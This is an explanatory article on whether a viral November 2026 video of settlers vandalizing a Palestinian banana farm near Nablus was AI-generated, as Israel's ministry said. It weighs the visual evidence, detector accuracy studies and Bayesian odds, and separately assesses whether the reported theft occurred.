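# The viral video of settlers vandalizing a Palestinian farm that Israel said was AI-generated

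## What did the video show, and what did Israel's ministry say about it?

In November 2026, a video spread on social media that seemed to show young Israeli settlers stealing bananas and wrecking irrigation equipment on a Palestinian farm near Nablus, a city in the northern West Bank. Settlers are Israeli civilians who live in settlements or smaller outposts in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. The video had more than 1.5 million views by the day after it appeared. Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism examined it and concluded that it was AI-generated.

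That conclusion is about the banana video, not about whether settlers took bananas from that farmland. Palestinian media had reported such a theft twelve days before the clip began to spread, and the theft could have happened even if the video was fabricated.

### Timeline

Baruch (2026) relayed the ministry's account in *Hilltop activists vandalizing a banana grove?*, an article on the Israeli news site Arutz Sheva. The dates for the clip come from that article, and so ultimately from the ministry.

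- 4 November 2026: the official Palestinian news agency reports a theft that same day. According to WAFA's *Israeli colonists steal banana harvest from Palestinian lands in Nablus* (2026), settlers raided an area called al-Masoudiya, damaged fencing and took the crop from about 250 banana trees.
- 7 November: Palestinian media again carry allegations of this kind, according to the ministry.
- 16 November: the banana video begins to spread, first on X, the social network that used to be Twitter.
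- 17 November: the clip passes 1.5 million views, counted across several platforms.
- 22 November: Arutz Sheva publishes the ministry's findings in Hebrew at 11:48, in English at 12:22 and in Russian at 13:25. JNS, a Jewish news agency, runs the story the same day.

Baruch does not say when the ministry issued its release. The first of these articles appeared six days after the clip, which had passed 1.5 million views by the time the second was published.

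### The clip, the place and the people

According to Baruch, the banana video purports to show Israeli "hilltop activists" stealing bananas and damaging a plantation and its irrigation system in al-Mas'udiya, northwest of Nablus. The ministry's findings also mention tools and people with visible hands and faces. The press accounts don't give the video's length or say what, if anything, the people in it say.

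The first post on X had a caption accusing Israeli hilltop activists of stealing crops and damaging Palestinian property. Baruch only paraphrases the caption, so its exact wording and language are unclear, and the phrase "hilltop activists" could be the poster's or the ministry's. Some people who shared the clip used Arabic hashtags about hilltop activists, which suggests that the label came from the online posts and not from the ministry.

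"Hilltop activists" is Arutz Sheva's usual phrase for what most English-language media call the hilltop youth. These are a loose group of young, radical settlers with no membership list, many of whom live in outposts they built on West Bank hills without the Israeli government's authorisation. Some of them have attacked Palestinians and destroyed trees and crops, so the banana video would not have looked far-fetched to a viewer who knew of those attacks. But WAFA's report of 4 November does not mention the hilltop youth. It attributed the theft to "colonists" and "settlers" in general, so the caption was more specific about the culprits than WAFA had been.

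Al-Masoudiya (also spelled al-Mas'udiya) is a real place where people live. Safa's *مستوطنون يقطعون المياه عن منطقة المسعودية شمال غرب نابلس* (2026) ("Settlers cut off water to the al-Mas'udiya area northwest of Nablus") describes it as part of the lands of Burqa, a Palestinian village. In Raya's *المستوطنون يستهدفون تهجير 13 عائلة من منطقة المسعودية* (2026), an interview published on 6 December, a local official who heads a committee to defend that land said settlers were trying to drive out about 70 people from 13 families.

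Other differences in naming are deliberate. Arutz Sheva calls the city "Shechem (Nablus)" and the West Bank "Judea and Samaria". Both names are biblical, and the second is also the Israeli state's official term for the territory. They emphasize a Jewish connection to the land that predates the present conflict. Palestinians say Nablus and, as Safa does, "the occupied West Bank", which emphasizes Israel's military rule.

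The reports also use different terms for the people involved. The Arabic version of the theft report, *مستعمرون يسرقون محصول الموز من أراضي المسعودية شمال غرب نابلس* (2026), from the official Palestinian agency WAFA, uses *musta'mirun*, "colonists", which implies that settlement is a colonial project. Safa, which is also Palestinian, uses the plainer *mustawtinun*, "settlers". WAFA's short English report uses both, with "colonists" in the headline and first sentence and "settlers" in the second. Arutz Sheva calls the farm a "Palestinian Arab plantation" in English but only "Palestinian" in Hebrew. These terms are a fair guide to a writer's politics, but they aren't evidence of whether a particular theft took place.

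### What the ministry found

The ministry mainly works with Jewish communities outside Israel and combats antisemitism, which it considers to include countering online campaigns against Israel. It runs an operation to monitor those campaigns. Ynetnews' *Most X accounts claiming to post from Gaza are run abroad* describes an earlier analysis of pro-Palestinian accounts by the ministry's National Center for Combating Antisemitism and Delegitimization, which used an X feature that shows where an account operates from. The ministry concluded that most accounts claiming to post from Gaza or the West Bank were abroad or in places it could not verify. The inquiry into the banana video was similar, in that it examined a clip and the accounts that shared it. Nothing in the press coverage suggests that anyone from the ministry visited the farm or spoke to its owners.

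The finding that the clip is AI-generated rests on visual evidence. According to Baruch, the ministry ran the video through analysis software, which flagged anomalies typical of AI-generated material. The article says that tools changed shape from one frame to the next, and that the figures' hands and faces were distorted in ways that did not fit real footage. Baruch does not name the software or the generator that supposedly made the clip, and gives no error rate or confidence score, which limits how far an outsider can check the result.

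The ministry also traced how the clip spread. After the first post on X, more accounts posted it, some with exactly the same caption. They included users in the United States, Brazil, Turkey, Qatar and Pakistan, and one account had about 774,000 followers. The ministry suspected that some of the accounts were bots, or automated accounts. These details are relevant to who promoted the video and how heavily, but they are weak evidence on whether it is genuine, since people can copy captions and bots can repost clips just as easily when the footage is real.

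The ministry was more careful about the theft reports than some of the headlines about its work. It acknowledged that Palestinian media had alleged banana theft and damage to irrigation in the area on 4 and 7 November, but objected that no verified pictures accompanied those reports and that it had found no independent confirmation from non-Palestinian outlets. It also said that the banana video was not footage of "the alleged incidents". In Baruch's account, the ministry never says that the incidents did not occur, so readers who took the exposure of the clip as proof that nobody stole any bananas went further than the ministry had.

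The video also differs slightly from WAFA's earlier report of 4 November, which mentioned fences and fruit but not irrigation, a prominent feature of the video. The irrigation allegation presumably came from another Palestinian report, perhaps the one of 7 November.

Finally, the ministry cited what it called a similar case, a video that circulated on X in October and purported to show olive trees being uprooted in the West Bank. The French broadcaster France 24 found that its maker had used Gemini, Google's AI system, and that a "like" sticker covered the watermark, which a generator adds to show where a video came from. The two videos are similar in subject and platform, but the reported evidence differs. France 24 could name the generator of the olive tree video, whereas published accounts of the banana video mention only visual anomalies.

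### What the officials said

Amichai Chikli, the minister, was one of two officials who commented. He called videos fabricated with AI "a destructive weapon in the battle for public opinion against Israel". The Hebrew phrase he used for the battle, *milhemet ha-toda'a*, literally means "the war of consciousness" and is a common Israeli expression for the contest over how the public at home and abroad sees the country's conflicts. Chikli said the case showed how quickly fabricated content could become supposed evidence on social media, and promised that "we will not allow lies to become truth".

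Avi Cohen Scali, the ministry's director general, spoke of "a significant development in the methods used to spread disinformation against Israel". By his account, these methods combine reports without independent verification, realistic AI videos, and networks of accounts repeating the same message, which together can create a false impression among millions of users within hours. He called for systematic monitoring of online content, technology that detects fabrications, and quick exposure of misleading material.

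In its findings, the ministry treated the reports of early November as unconfirmed, but its director general, Cohen Scali, described them as a component of disinformation, alongside the fake video and the suspect accounts. That description would be justified if the reports were false or if the people behind them had also made the video. The ministry's findings, as the press relayed them, establish neither, and they do not identify who made the video.

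### How the findings reached the public

Searches found no copy of the ministry's own publication, so this account of its findings relies on news articles. The fullest are from Arutz Sheva, a right-wing outlet with long-standing ties to the settlement movement. The earliest, Baruch's *פעילי גבעות משחיתים מטע בננות?* (2026), is the Hebrew original of the English article. Kener's *Фейковое видео против «молодежи холмов» набрало миллионы просмотров* (2026), whose Russian headline means "Fake video against the 'hilltop youth' gets millions of views", followed an hour after the English version. The Arutz Sheva articles all print the same English line above the text, "This is an AI-generated fake video being presented as real footage". Botbol's *Viral video of Jewish youth raiding Palestinian plantation is AI fake* (2026), published by JNS, covered the ministry's announcement on the same day. Searches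 found no coverage by a large international news organisation. All these articles rely on one investigation, so having several of them does not strengthen the finding.

The accounts differ most noticeably on the view count. Baruch's headline and opening sentence have "millions of views", while the subheading and body of the article give the ministry's figure of more than 1.5 million, the only specific number. Both could be right if the clip kept gaining views between 17 and 22 November, but the article contains no later count.

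Translation accounts for several smaller differences. The items that changed shape are "tools" in the English version, "objects" in Kener's, and *kelim* in Baruch's Hebrew version, a word that can also mean utensils or containers. It is therefore not certain whether the software flagged shears, a crate or something else. The distortions of hands and faces do not match real filming in the Hebrew and English versions, but are "impossible" in real filming in the Russian, which is a stronger claim. The shared caption appears "in some cases" in the Hebrew and English but "often" in the Russian. Kener also dates the olive tree video to October of last year, while the Hebrew phrase most naturally means the October just past. The Hebrew is safer to rely on for each of these points because it came first and the ministry's officials presumably gave their statements in Hebrew.

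The wording grew harsher as the story spread. On 24 November, *AI Fake Shows 'Jews Vandalizing' Banana Plantation* (Words Matter, 2026), a user's post on the conservative American forum Free Republic, reproduced the opening lines of a story credited to C14 News and dated the day before. According to those lines, the ministry had exposed "an orchestrated online campaign", and the clip had spread "with antisemitic incitement". Arutz Sheva's articles contain neither claim. They mention suspected bots and repeated captions, which might be signs of orchestration, but give no example of antisemitic text in the posts. The forum user added the label "Pallywood", a derogatory term for the idea that Palestinians routinely stage footage of their own suffering.

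## How strong is the evidence that the video was made with AI?

The published evidence makes it likely that the banana video is AI-made, but does not prove it. The main evidence is that the tools change shape between frames, a visible error that video generators make. The ministry also reported distorted hands and faces, which are common in AI video, but ordinary compression can cause similar distortions in real footage. The ministry used analysis software too, but the press accounts don't name it, so its result could be quite informative or almost useless.

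### How a generator produces a video

Most current video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a very large number of real videos and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise accurately. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it little by little, producing a new video that resembles the training videos without copying any one of them.

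A typical system goes from a prompt to a finished clip in four steps:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt ("young men cutting bananas in a grove", say) into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The system fills a grid with random noise. The grid represents the whole clip in compressed form, and its dimensions are width, height and time.
3. The network passes over the grid repeatedly, often dozens of times, removing some noise each time in a way that fits the prompt. In many recent systems this network is a transformer, which can relate each part of the grid to every other part, including parts that represent earlier and later moments.
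4. A decoder expands the grid into full-size frames.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) describes one such system, LTX-Video, which compresses video data by a factor of 192 before the transformer processes it. This compression lets it produce five seconds of video in two seconds on one high-end chip.

A user can also give the system a still image, and it will generate frames that continue from it. Someone could have started from a real photograph of a banana grove, even one in al-Mas'udiya. If so, recognisable trees or hills in the clip would be poor evidence that anyone had filmed a theft there.

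### Why tools, hands and faces go wrong

Real shears keep their shape on film because they are solid. An AI video generator has no shears to film, so it keeps their shape consistent only because objects in its training videos usually looked much the same from one moment to the next. This works most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed.

Tools are hard for the network to generate consistently because they are thin, move quickly, and are often partly covered by hands or leaves. When a pair of shears passes behind a leaf, the network has to fill in what comes out the other side, and a saw or a stick may fit the surrounding picture about as well. The tool can then change shape between frames, as the ministry reported.

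Hands are also difficult to generate, because fingers bend, cross and hide one another. The number of visible fingers varies constantly in real footage, so a network trained on that footage can easily add a finger or merge two. Compression makes this worse. A hand 40 pixels across takes up 38,400 colour values over eight frames. At LTX-Video's rate of compression, the decoder has to reconstruct every finger from about 200 numbers.

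Faces in a wide shot lose detail in the same way. When a person turns, the network also has to generate a side of the face it hasn't shown before, and the person's features may change. Viewers notice small errors in faces more easily than in leaves or soil, which is partly why faces come up so often in reports of AI video.

AI-generated videos sometimes get whole bodies wrong. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact examined a March 2026 video that purported to show Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lying injured on rubble. Two workers in it seemed to merge, and another vanished.

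Such errors have become rarer as AI video generators have improved, so finding one is stronger evidence that a clip is fake than finding none is that it is real.

### What else can distort real footage

Compression is the most common alternative explanation. Most video files store a complete picture only now and then, and for the frames in between they mostly record how blocks of pixels have moved. When a social media platform shrinks the file, those records become cruder, so fine detail smears and part of an object can lag behind the rest or jump. The platform may compress the clip again each time someone downloads and reposts it.

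Netanyahu's appearances in March 2026 show how easily people mistake such flaws for signs of AI. After he gave a press briefing on 12 March, X users shared a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers, and claimed that he was dead and the briefing was AI-generated. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, attributed the extra finger to a shadow on the side of his hand and noted that the full video shows five fingers on each hand. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM attributed it to the bulge of the palm below the little finger. IBTimes UK's *Benjamin Netanyahu 'Clone' Theories Explained* adds that motion blur and compression can make fingers look doubled or merged in a screenshot, especially when it is heavily zoomed. Grok, the chatbot built into X, nevertheless told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

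The shape-changing tools more closely resemble the oddities in another real Netanyahu video, filmed in a café. Users pointed to a pocket that seemed to warp or jump, coffee that stayed still in its cup, and stains that disappeared. BOOM attributed these mostly to heavy compression and noted that the stains disappeared across an obvious cut.

Phone cameras can also distort fast-moving objects. Most record each frame line by line, so such an object changes position while the camera is still recording the frame. This effect, called rolling shutter, can make a straight stick look bent as someone swings it.

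AI enhancement is harder to rule out. Someone who finds a small, blurry clip may enlarge it before posting it. Simple upscaling blends neighbouring pixels and leaves the picture soft, but AI enhancement tools add detail that the camera never recorded. This detail can vary from frame to frame, particularly in faces, fingers and the edges of objects. A detector (software that estimates whether a video was made or altered with AI) might be right to flag a clip with these artefacts, even though a camera filmed the event.

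In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on real videos they had altered with AI to replace a person, change the lighting or extend the action. If the banana video is a similar mix of real and synthetic footage, "AI-generated" would be only partly accurate.

These causes explain some of the reported artefacts much better than others. Compression and blur explain distorted hands and faces well, especially if the people in the clip are small or far away, but they don't explain a tool that turns into a different tool well. Compression removes detail but seldom adds a second blade, and a distorted object usually recovers its shape when it slows down or the next complete frame arrives. A stick bent by rolling shutter straightens when it stops moving. AI enhancement may alter the teeth of a saw, but it works from recorded frames, so it tends to preserve the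 outline.

An AI image from May 2025 purported to show Jewish settlers pouring liquid over two elderly Palestinian women in wheelchairs. Schenk (2025), in *AI Image Does NOT Show Actual Jewish Settlers Splashing Liquid*, pointed out odd hands and a missing wheelchair wheel. The missing wheel is the better clue that the image was AI-generated, because a bad copy of a real photograph might well have odd hands but would still have the wheel.

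The strength of the evidence that the banana video was made with AI depends largely on how the tools changed. It would be strong if a tool turned into something else while moving slowly in clear view, but weak if the tool only looked wrong for a few blurred frames. The description in Baruch, "tools that changed shape between frames", fits both cases.

### What the ministry did not report

Besides the software's name and error rate, the press accounts of the ministry's findings leave out other things that an outsider would need to check them:

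- **The file.** They don't specify whether the ministry analysed the first upload or a later copy that a platform had compressed again.
- **A watermark check.** They don't mention whether anyone looked for the hidden marks that some generators add.
- **The frames.** Arutz Sheva published a still from the clip, but a still cannot show an object changing between frames.

The ministry may have recorded some of this in its own document, but fact-checkers often publish it. In July 2025 the European Broadcasting Union's verification service examined several videos of supposed Israeli airstrikes on Damascus. One carried no Google watermark, so EBU Spotlight's *Wave of AI videos falsely depict Israeli airstrikes in Syria* (2025) relied on visual evidence, as the ministry did, but described it in enough detail for a reader to check. The building became more pixellated in the frame where the projectile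 hit, and the explosion seemed to begin before the projectile arrived. The upper façade also did not match any available view of Syria's real defence ministry, which is a useful comparison because compression cannot change a building's design.

Assessments by named experts also help, partly because experts sometimes find no sign that a clip is fake. The British charity Full Fact asked two specialists in detecting fakes, Hany Farid and Siwei Lyu, about a set of videos of Israeli attacks on Iran. Both thought one of the clips was probably real, and Farid said he had found no evidence that it was AI-generated.

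### How well people recognise AI video

People are poor at telling AI-generated videos from real ones, so the fact that many viewers seem to have accepted the banana video as real is not evidence that it was. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 adults who did not work with AI, computer graphics or video. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from text.

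Participants made the opposite mistake with outdoor scenes, recognizing real footage of natural environments as real only about 48% of the time. This is relevant to the farm video, which was set in a banana grove, but the study included only six real clips of this kind. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers generally tend to assume a video is synthetic, but their averages don't support this for the clips as a whole. Participants judged about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones to be AI-generated, which is less than half of the total.

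Videos from newer and better generators are harder to recognise as AI-generated. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine generators continue each one from its first frame. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, compared with 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator. All five reviewers judged 633 of the generated clips to be real.

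Expertise doesn't seem to help much in spotting AI-generated video. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips that had been compressed by social media. The students were right 55% of the time and the specialists 52%. Calling every clip fake would have scored 55%. Neither group did well, though there were too few specialists and clips for the gap between the groups to mean much.

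Some people also overestimate how well they can tell AI videos from real ones. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 42 clips, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and found that this overconfidence was associated with people's intentions to share the videos.

### How well detectors recognise AI video

Some detectors measure faint pixel patterns that generators leave behind, and some measure how the picture changes from frame to frame. Others are built on language models that can process video, and many of these produce written explanations.

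Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited. Roughly half of the source videos showed crime, disasters, surveillance footage or war. They compressed every video between one and 20 times to imitate what X, TikTok, WhatsApp and other platforms do to uploads. They then compared the detectors at a setting where each wrongly flagged only 1% of real videos as AI. Such a strict limit makes sense when a flag amounts to a public accusation of fakery. At that setting, the best detector, WaveRep, caught about 14% of the fakes.

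The researchers traced the failures to two separate causes: unfamiliar material and the compression that comes with reposting. They measured the effect of each using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Skyra-RL, a detector built on a language model, scored 0.74 on an existing test set and 0.63 on the new videos before any compression. WaveRep scored 0.93 on the uncompressed videos but fell almost to 0.5 within five rounds of compression, which removes the faint patterns that WaveRep measures.

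Liang and colleagues found similar drops. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public test sets, but averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on fakes from the nine generators in the study. Detectors based on language models and trained specifically to spot fakes caught 46% of them before the researchers simulated the effects of sharing a video, and 1.4% after.

Most of these failures are missed fakes, but false positives matter more here because the ministry's software flagged the clip. Liu and colleagues found that flaws typical of phone cameras, such as rolling shutter, autofocus that keeps readjusting and grainy low-light footage, sharply increased false positives for some detectors. The share of real videos wrongly flagged by D3, which measures changes between frames, rose by 39 percentage points. A tool changing shape is also a change between frames. If the ministry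 used software of this type, shaky phone footage of a real farm is the kind most likely to mislead it.

### A worked example in odds

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence could change a reasonable person's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the banana video. Suppose that, before any analysis, the odds that a clip like this is AI-made are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each sign of AI multiplies those odds by the share of fakes that show the sign, divided by the share of real clips that show it.

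- **The detector.** It flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real clips, so a flag multiplies the odds by 9. They become 9 to 4, or about 69%.
- **The shape-changing tool.** It appears in 60% of fakes and 2% of real clips, so it multiplies the odds by 30. Without the detector, they become 30 to 4, or about 88%.
- **Both together.** If the two signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 270. The odds become 270 to 4, or about 98.5%.

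The detector's result and the tool that changes shape are independent evidence only if the detector is no more likely to flag a clip with such a tool than one without, both among fake clips and among real ones. That is doubtful, because heavy compression or rolling shutter could warp a tool in a real video and also trigger the detector.

The ministry may not even have had two separate signs. According to Baruch, the analysis software identified the anomalies, including the shape-changing tools, so counting the software's verdict and the tools separately could count one observation twice. Suppose that, among clips with a shape-changing tool, the detector flags 95% of the fakes and 60% of the real ones. Its flag then multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, and the combined probability is 92%, not 98.5%. The distorted hands and faces raise the same problem, since whatever distorted the tools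 may also have distorted the hands and faces.

The result also depends heavily on how often real clips show the sign. If compression makes a tool seem to change shape in 10% of real clips instead of 2%, the multiplier drops from 30 to 6, and the probability without the detector drops from 88% to 60%. This rate depends on how closely people look. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, and someone who examines all of them for errors will find more than a casual viewer would, even in real footage. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, told BOOM that people often start from a conclusion and then look for evidence that fits it. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the ministry checked genuine farm footage in the same way.

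Real detectors vary far more than the invented one. The table shows the same calculation for results from Liu and colleagues, with each detector at its normal settings and the same 20% starting point. The last row shows the result for the people they surveyed.

| Judge | AI videos flagged | Real videos flagged | Odds multiplied by | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% | 24 | 86% |
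| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11 | 73% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 13.8% | 5.4% | 2.6 | 39% |
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 | 30% |
| FIRE | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Human viewers | 44.5% | 33.1% | 1.3 | 25% |

A flag from WaveRep is the most informative, even though WaveRep misses most fakes, because it so rarely flags a real video. Its multiplier is imprecise, since it rests on about 15 false positives among some 3,000 real videos. A flag from FIRE is worthless because FIRE flags every video, real or fake. So even a claim that the ministry's software detects nearly all AI videos would be of little use without its false positive rate.

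### Has anyone else checked the video?

One news search each in Arabic, Hebrew, English and French, and one general web search in English, found no independent check of the banana video. These searches were brief and could have missed a small fact-checking site or a social media thread.

An investigator without special access could find the earliest surviving upload, go through it frame by frame to see whether a tool changes while in clear view, and compare the trees, terrain and irrigation pipes with photographs of al-Mas'udiya. It would also help to find the same scene in older, unrelated footage, or to get an original recording from whoever filmed it, if anyone did.

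Official judgements of this kind are sometimes wrong. The Israeli news site Walla reported in *חרדים רקדו על קבר בן גוריון, המשטרה חשדה ב-AI* ("Haredim danced on Ben-Gurion's grave, the police suspected AI") that police had judged a photograph of young ultra-Orthodox Jews dancing on the grave of David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, to be fake. Video of the event surfaced more than a year after the photograph spread.

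## Did the theft and damage shown in the video happen?

The theft probably happened, but the published evidence for it comes from local Palestinian sources. WAFA named two landowners and gave a count of the trees, and Palestinian outlets had reported attacks in al-Mas'udiya since at least June. The evidence of irrigation damage is vaguer. According to the ministry, Palestinian media reported such damage in early November. In December, a local official described it but didn't say when it happened.

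### Does the fake video make the theft less likely?

Whether the theft happened makes almost no difference to whether the video is AI-generated. WAFA reported the theft twelve days before the clip began to spread, so anyone who wanted to generate a video of it could have taken the place, the crop and the people it blamed from that report, whether or not the report was true.

Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. What matters is how likely a fake clip was if the theft happened, compared with how likely it was if the theft didn't happen. Suppose the early reports made the theft 70% likely, which is odds of 7 to 3, and that any report of this kind has a 2% chance of inspiring a fake video. The 2% applies to true and false reports alike, so the odds stay at 7 to 3 after the fake appears. (All the numbers in this argument are illustrative.)

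One objection is that people with real footage don't need a fake. If 20% of real thefts produce usable footage, and nobody fakes a video of those, a true report leads to a fake 1.6% of the time instead of 2%, and the probability that the theft happened drops from 70% to 65%. But this objection rests on the lack of genuine pictures, which the ministry raised separately and which shouldn't be counted twice.

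A more serious possibility is that the same people invented the theft and made the video. If one in ten false reports comes from people who also plan a video, and half of them make one, a fake follows 6.8% of false reports but still only 2% of true ones, and the probability that the theft happened drops to 41%. Evidence of a link between WAFA's sources and the maker of the clip would therefore matter a great deal, but the press accounts of the ministry's findings contain none.

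However, a real theft angers the people who know about it, and if nobody filmed it, one of them might generate a video to illustrate it. That would make a fake somewhat more likely to follow a true report than a false one.

Confirming the theft would do little to show that the video is real. It would mean that there had been something to film, but it wouldn't explain why tools changed shape between frames. The clip can't be footage of the theft if nobody took any bananas, but showing that the clip is fake leaves the theft about as likely as before.

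### What WAFA reported on 4 November

WAFA published a two-sentence report in English at 1:59 pm on Wednesday 4 November, the day of the alleged theft. The agency, citing "local sources", said settlers had raided the area, damaged the fencing around land belonging to Diab and Abd al-Salam Hajja, and taken the crop from about 250 banana trees.

The owners' names and the number of trees are the most useful details because someone could check them. WAFA did not give the time of the raid, the number of settlers or the value of the crop. It quoted no witnesses and included no comment from the Israeli police or army.

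WAFA's news list for that afternoon has two items with the same headline, published a minute apart. The second looks like a duplicate or a correction, not a separate report. The Arabic version has the agency's logo instead of a photograph. Another Arabic headline that day was about settlers attacking two homes in Sebastia, a town close to al-Mas'udiya. If that report is right, settlers were active in the area on the day of the theft, but it also comes from WAFA.

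Growers commonly plant between 1,500 and 2,500 banana trees per hectare, so 250 trees would cover about a tenth to a sixth of a hectare. Each tree carries one bunch at a time, and a bunch can easily weigh 20 kilograms. If every tree had a ripe bunch, the thieves would have taken about five tonnes of fruit. They would have needed vehicles and considerable time, and left hundreds of freshly cut stalks behind. The haul would be smaller if only some of the fruit was ripe, but a theft close to this size should have left traces that a visitor could photograph for days afterwards.

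### The report of 7 November

Three news searches in Arabic did not find the 7 November report that the ministry cited, so it is unclear what that report added. Baruch describes the early November reports together, without saying which details appeared on which date. The 7 November report may be the source of the irrigation allegation, which is not in WAFA's 4 November text.

The report of 7 November does not necessarily describe a second banana theft. It could be a follow-up with more detail about the first, or a round-up of several incidents, possibly including the olive theft reported on 6 November in WAFA's *Colonists steal olive harvest from Palestinian farm northwest of Nablus* (2026). In that report, unnamed local sources said settlers had taken olives from a farm in al-Mas'udiya. WAFA did not name the farmer, so this claim is harder to check than the one about the bananas.

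### The irrigation project

The fullest account of damage to irrigation comes from an interview with Dhiab Hajji, head of the al-Mas'udiya Land Defense Committee, which Raya published on 6 December. Hajji described a project, completed about three years earlier, that supplies farms with wastewater treated for irrigation. It cost about 13 million euros and had German support through KfW, the country's state-owned development bank. The municipality of Nablus, the Palestinian agriculture ministry, several villages and the local Wadi al-Sha'ir association also took part.

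Hajji said settlers uprooted and cut down newly planted trees, attacked the water pipes and the main tank, and stole fencing and crops, including olives and bananas. He said the attacks had completely shut down the project, and that Israeli soldiers and police had protected the attackers.

The interview helps explain why there were bananas in al-Mas'udiya. Bananas need heat and a lot of water, and Palestinian growers mostly plant them around Jericho, in the Jordan Valley, rather than in the hills near Nablus. According to Hajji, farmers in al-Mas'udiya were growing them for the first time. A new irrigation scheme makes that believable, and a raid on the bananas could easily have damaged its pipes.

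But Hajji didn't say when the pipes were damaged, so the interview can't show that it happened on 4 November. The interview also came out 20 days after the clip began to spread, so the clip could have influenced what Hajji or the interviewer chose to mention. If the ministry is right that Palestinian media made the irrigation claim on 4 or 7 November, though, the claim can't have come from the clip.

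Hajji also has a stake in the project as a founder and deputy head of the Wadi al-Sha'ir association. KfW, a bank that helped pay for the pipes and tank, is a better prospect for independent confirmation. It has its own reasons to find out whether they still work, and its records could show when they stopped.

### Is the landowner also the main source?

One of the two landowners may be Hajji himself. WAFA called the owner "Diab Hajja" on 4 November. It called the head of the committee "Diab Hajji" in *Colonists cut water supply line to al-Masoudiya area northwest of Nablus* (2026), from 19 November, and "Dhiab Hajji" in *Israeli colonists steal farmer's tractor, olive harvest northwest of Nablus* (2026), from October. Since WAFA spelled the committee head's first name two ways, it could have done the same with his surname. The place and the subject also fit. But WAFA doesn't say in any of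 these reports that they are the same man, and relatives in a small farming community often share names.

If they are the same man, the claim is stronger in some ways. The owner of a banana grove would know how many trees it had and whether the fruit was gone. He would also risk being caught if he invented a theft, because neighbours, project partners and journalists could visit and find the bananas still there.

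It would also mean that the alleged victim leads a campaign against the settlers he accuses and helps run the irrigation project they allegedly wrecked. Such a person might exaggerate the loss, or blame settlers for a theft that nobody saw. WAFA's "local sources" might be Hajji himself, in which case the agency left out something readers would want to know. A loss of bananas is easier to establish than who took them, and WAFA did not explain how its sources knew that settlers were responsible.

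Hajji's accounts also differ on dates. He told Raya that the latest cut to water and electricity began on 8 November. WAFA reported that settlers cut the main water line on 19 November, and cited Hajji as saying the area had already been without electricity for more than two months because settlers had cut down power poles and stopped repair crews. Both accounts say residents had lost water and electricity. There may have been several cuts and partial repairs, since Hajji told Raya that the cuts had recurred over about three months. Hajji or the journalists may also have mixed up the dates. These differences are a reason to treat exact figures from the reports, such as the 250 trees, as approximate.

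WAFA is not a neutral outlet either. It ends its October report on the stolen tractor with standard paragraphs that call settler violence "routine" and say Israeli authorities rarely prosecute it. It also puts the number of settlers in the West Bank and East Jerusalem at about one million, while most estimates are closer to 750,000. This suggests that WAFA doesn't check figures that suit its case very carefully, but it doesn't mean the agency invented the farm, the two owners or the theft.

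### How strong is the ministry's objection?

The ministry objected that the theft reports lacked verified pictures and non-Palestinian confirmation, and both objections are fair. Baruch's Hebrew original, like the English version, refers to "verified" visual evidence, so the ministry may have seen no pictures or may have seen some that it couldn't verify.

The lack of pictures is the stronger evidence of the two. Farmers have phones, and a cut fence and rows of stripped banana trees are easy to photograph. Still, owners may photograph the damage for a complaint or for their neighbours without posting it, and a local photo may never reach an official in Jerusalem. If 60% of real thefts of this size leave no verified picture online, compared with 95% of invented ones, the lack of pictures lowers the probability of the theft from the same initial 70% to about 60%.

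The lack of outside coverage is weaker evidence, because foreign and Israeli media seldom cover stolen fruit when nobody has been hurt. If they ignore 90% of real thefts and 99% of invented ones, the lack of coverage alone lowers the probability of the theft from 70% to 68%. Both points together lower it to about 57%, or to slightly above that if outlets ignored the story because it had no pictures. On these numbers, the ministry's objections make the theft less likely, but still more likely than not.

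By the same standard, the ministry's conclusion about the video is also unconfirmed, since searches found no independent check of it. If only confirmed claims counted, we couldn't say whether the theft happened or whether the video was fake.

Photographs also need checking. When Safa reported the theft of the tractor in October 2026, it used an image whose web address dates it to October 2023, so the image isn't evidence of the theft. News sites often illustrate short items with old pictures, and regular readers may not be misled by this one.

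The owners could strengthen the evidence by providing the original photo files of the cut stalks and the fence, so that an investigator could check when and where they were taken. Satellite images from before and after 4 November could at least show whether there was a banana grove on the Hajja land, although they might not show missing fruit. A complaint to the Israeli police would put a date on the allegation, and a visit by a journalist or human rights group would provide a witness from outside the dispute.

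### Other reports from al-Mas'udiya in 2026

Palestinian outlets published at least eleven reports of settler attacks in al-Mas'udiya between 6 June and 6 December 2026, including the banana theft. In the first, WAFA's *Israeli colonists vandalize, cause damage to agricultural crops near Nablus* (2026), Hajji said dozens of settlers had let their livestock loose among the crops. Nine days later, the Palestine News Network reported that settlers had burned wheat fields, thrown stones and tried to break into a house. WAFA published a third June report, *Colonists attack al-Masoudiya area northwest of Nablus* (2026), on the 29th.

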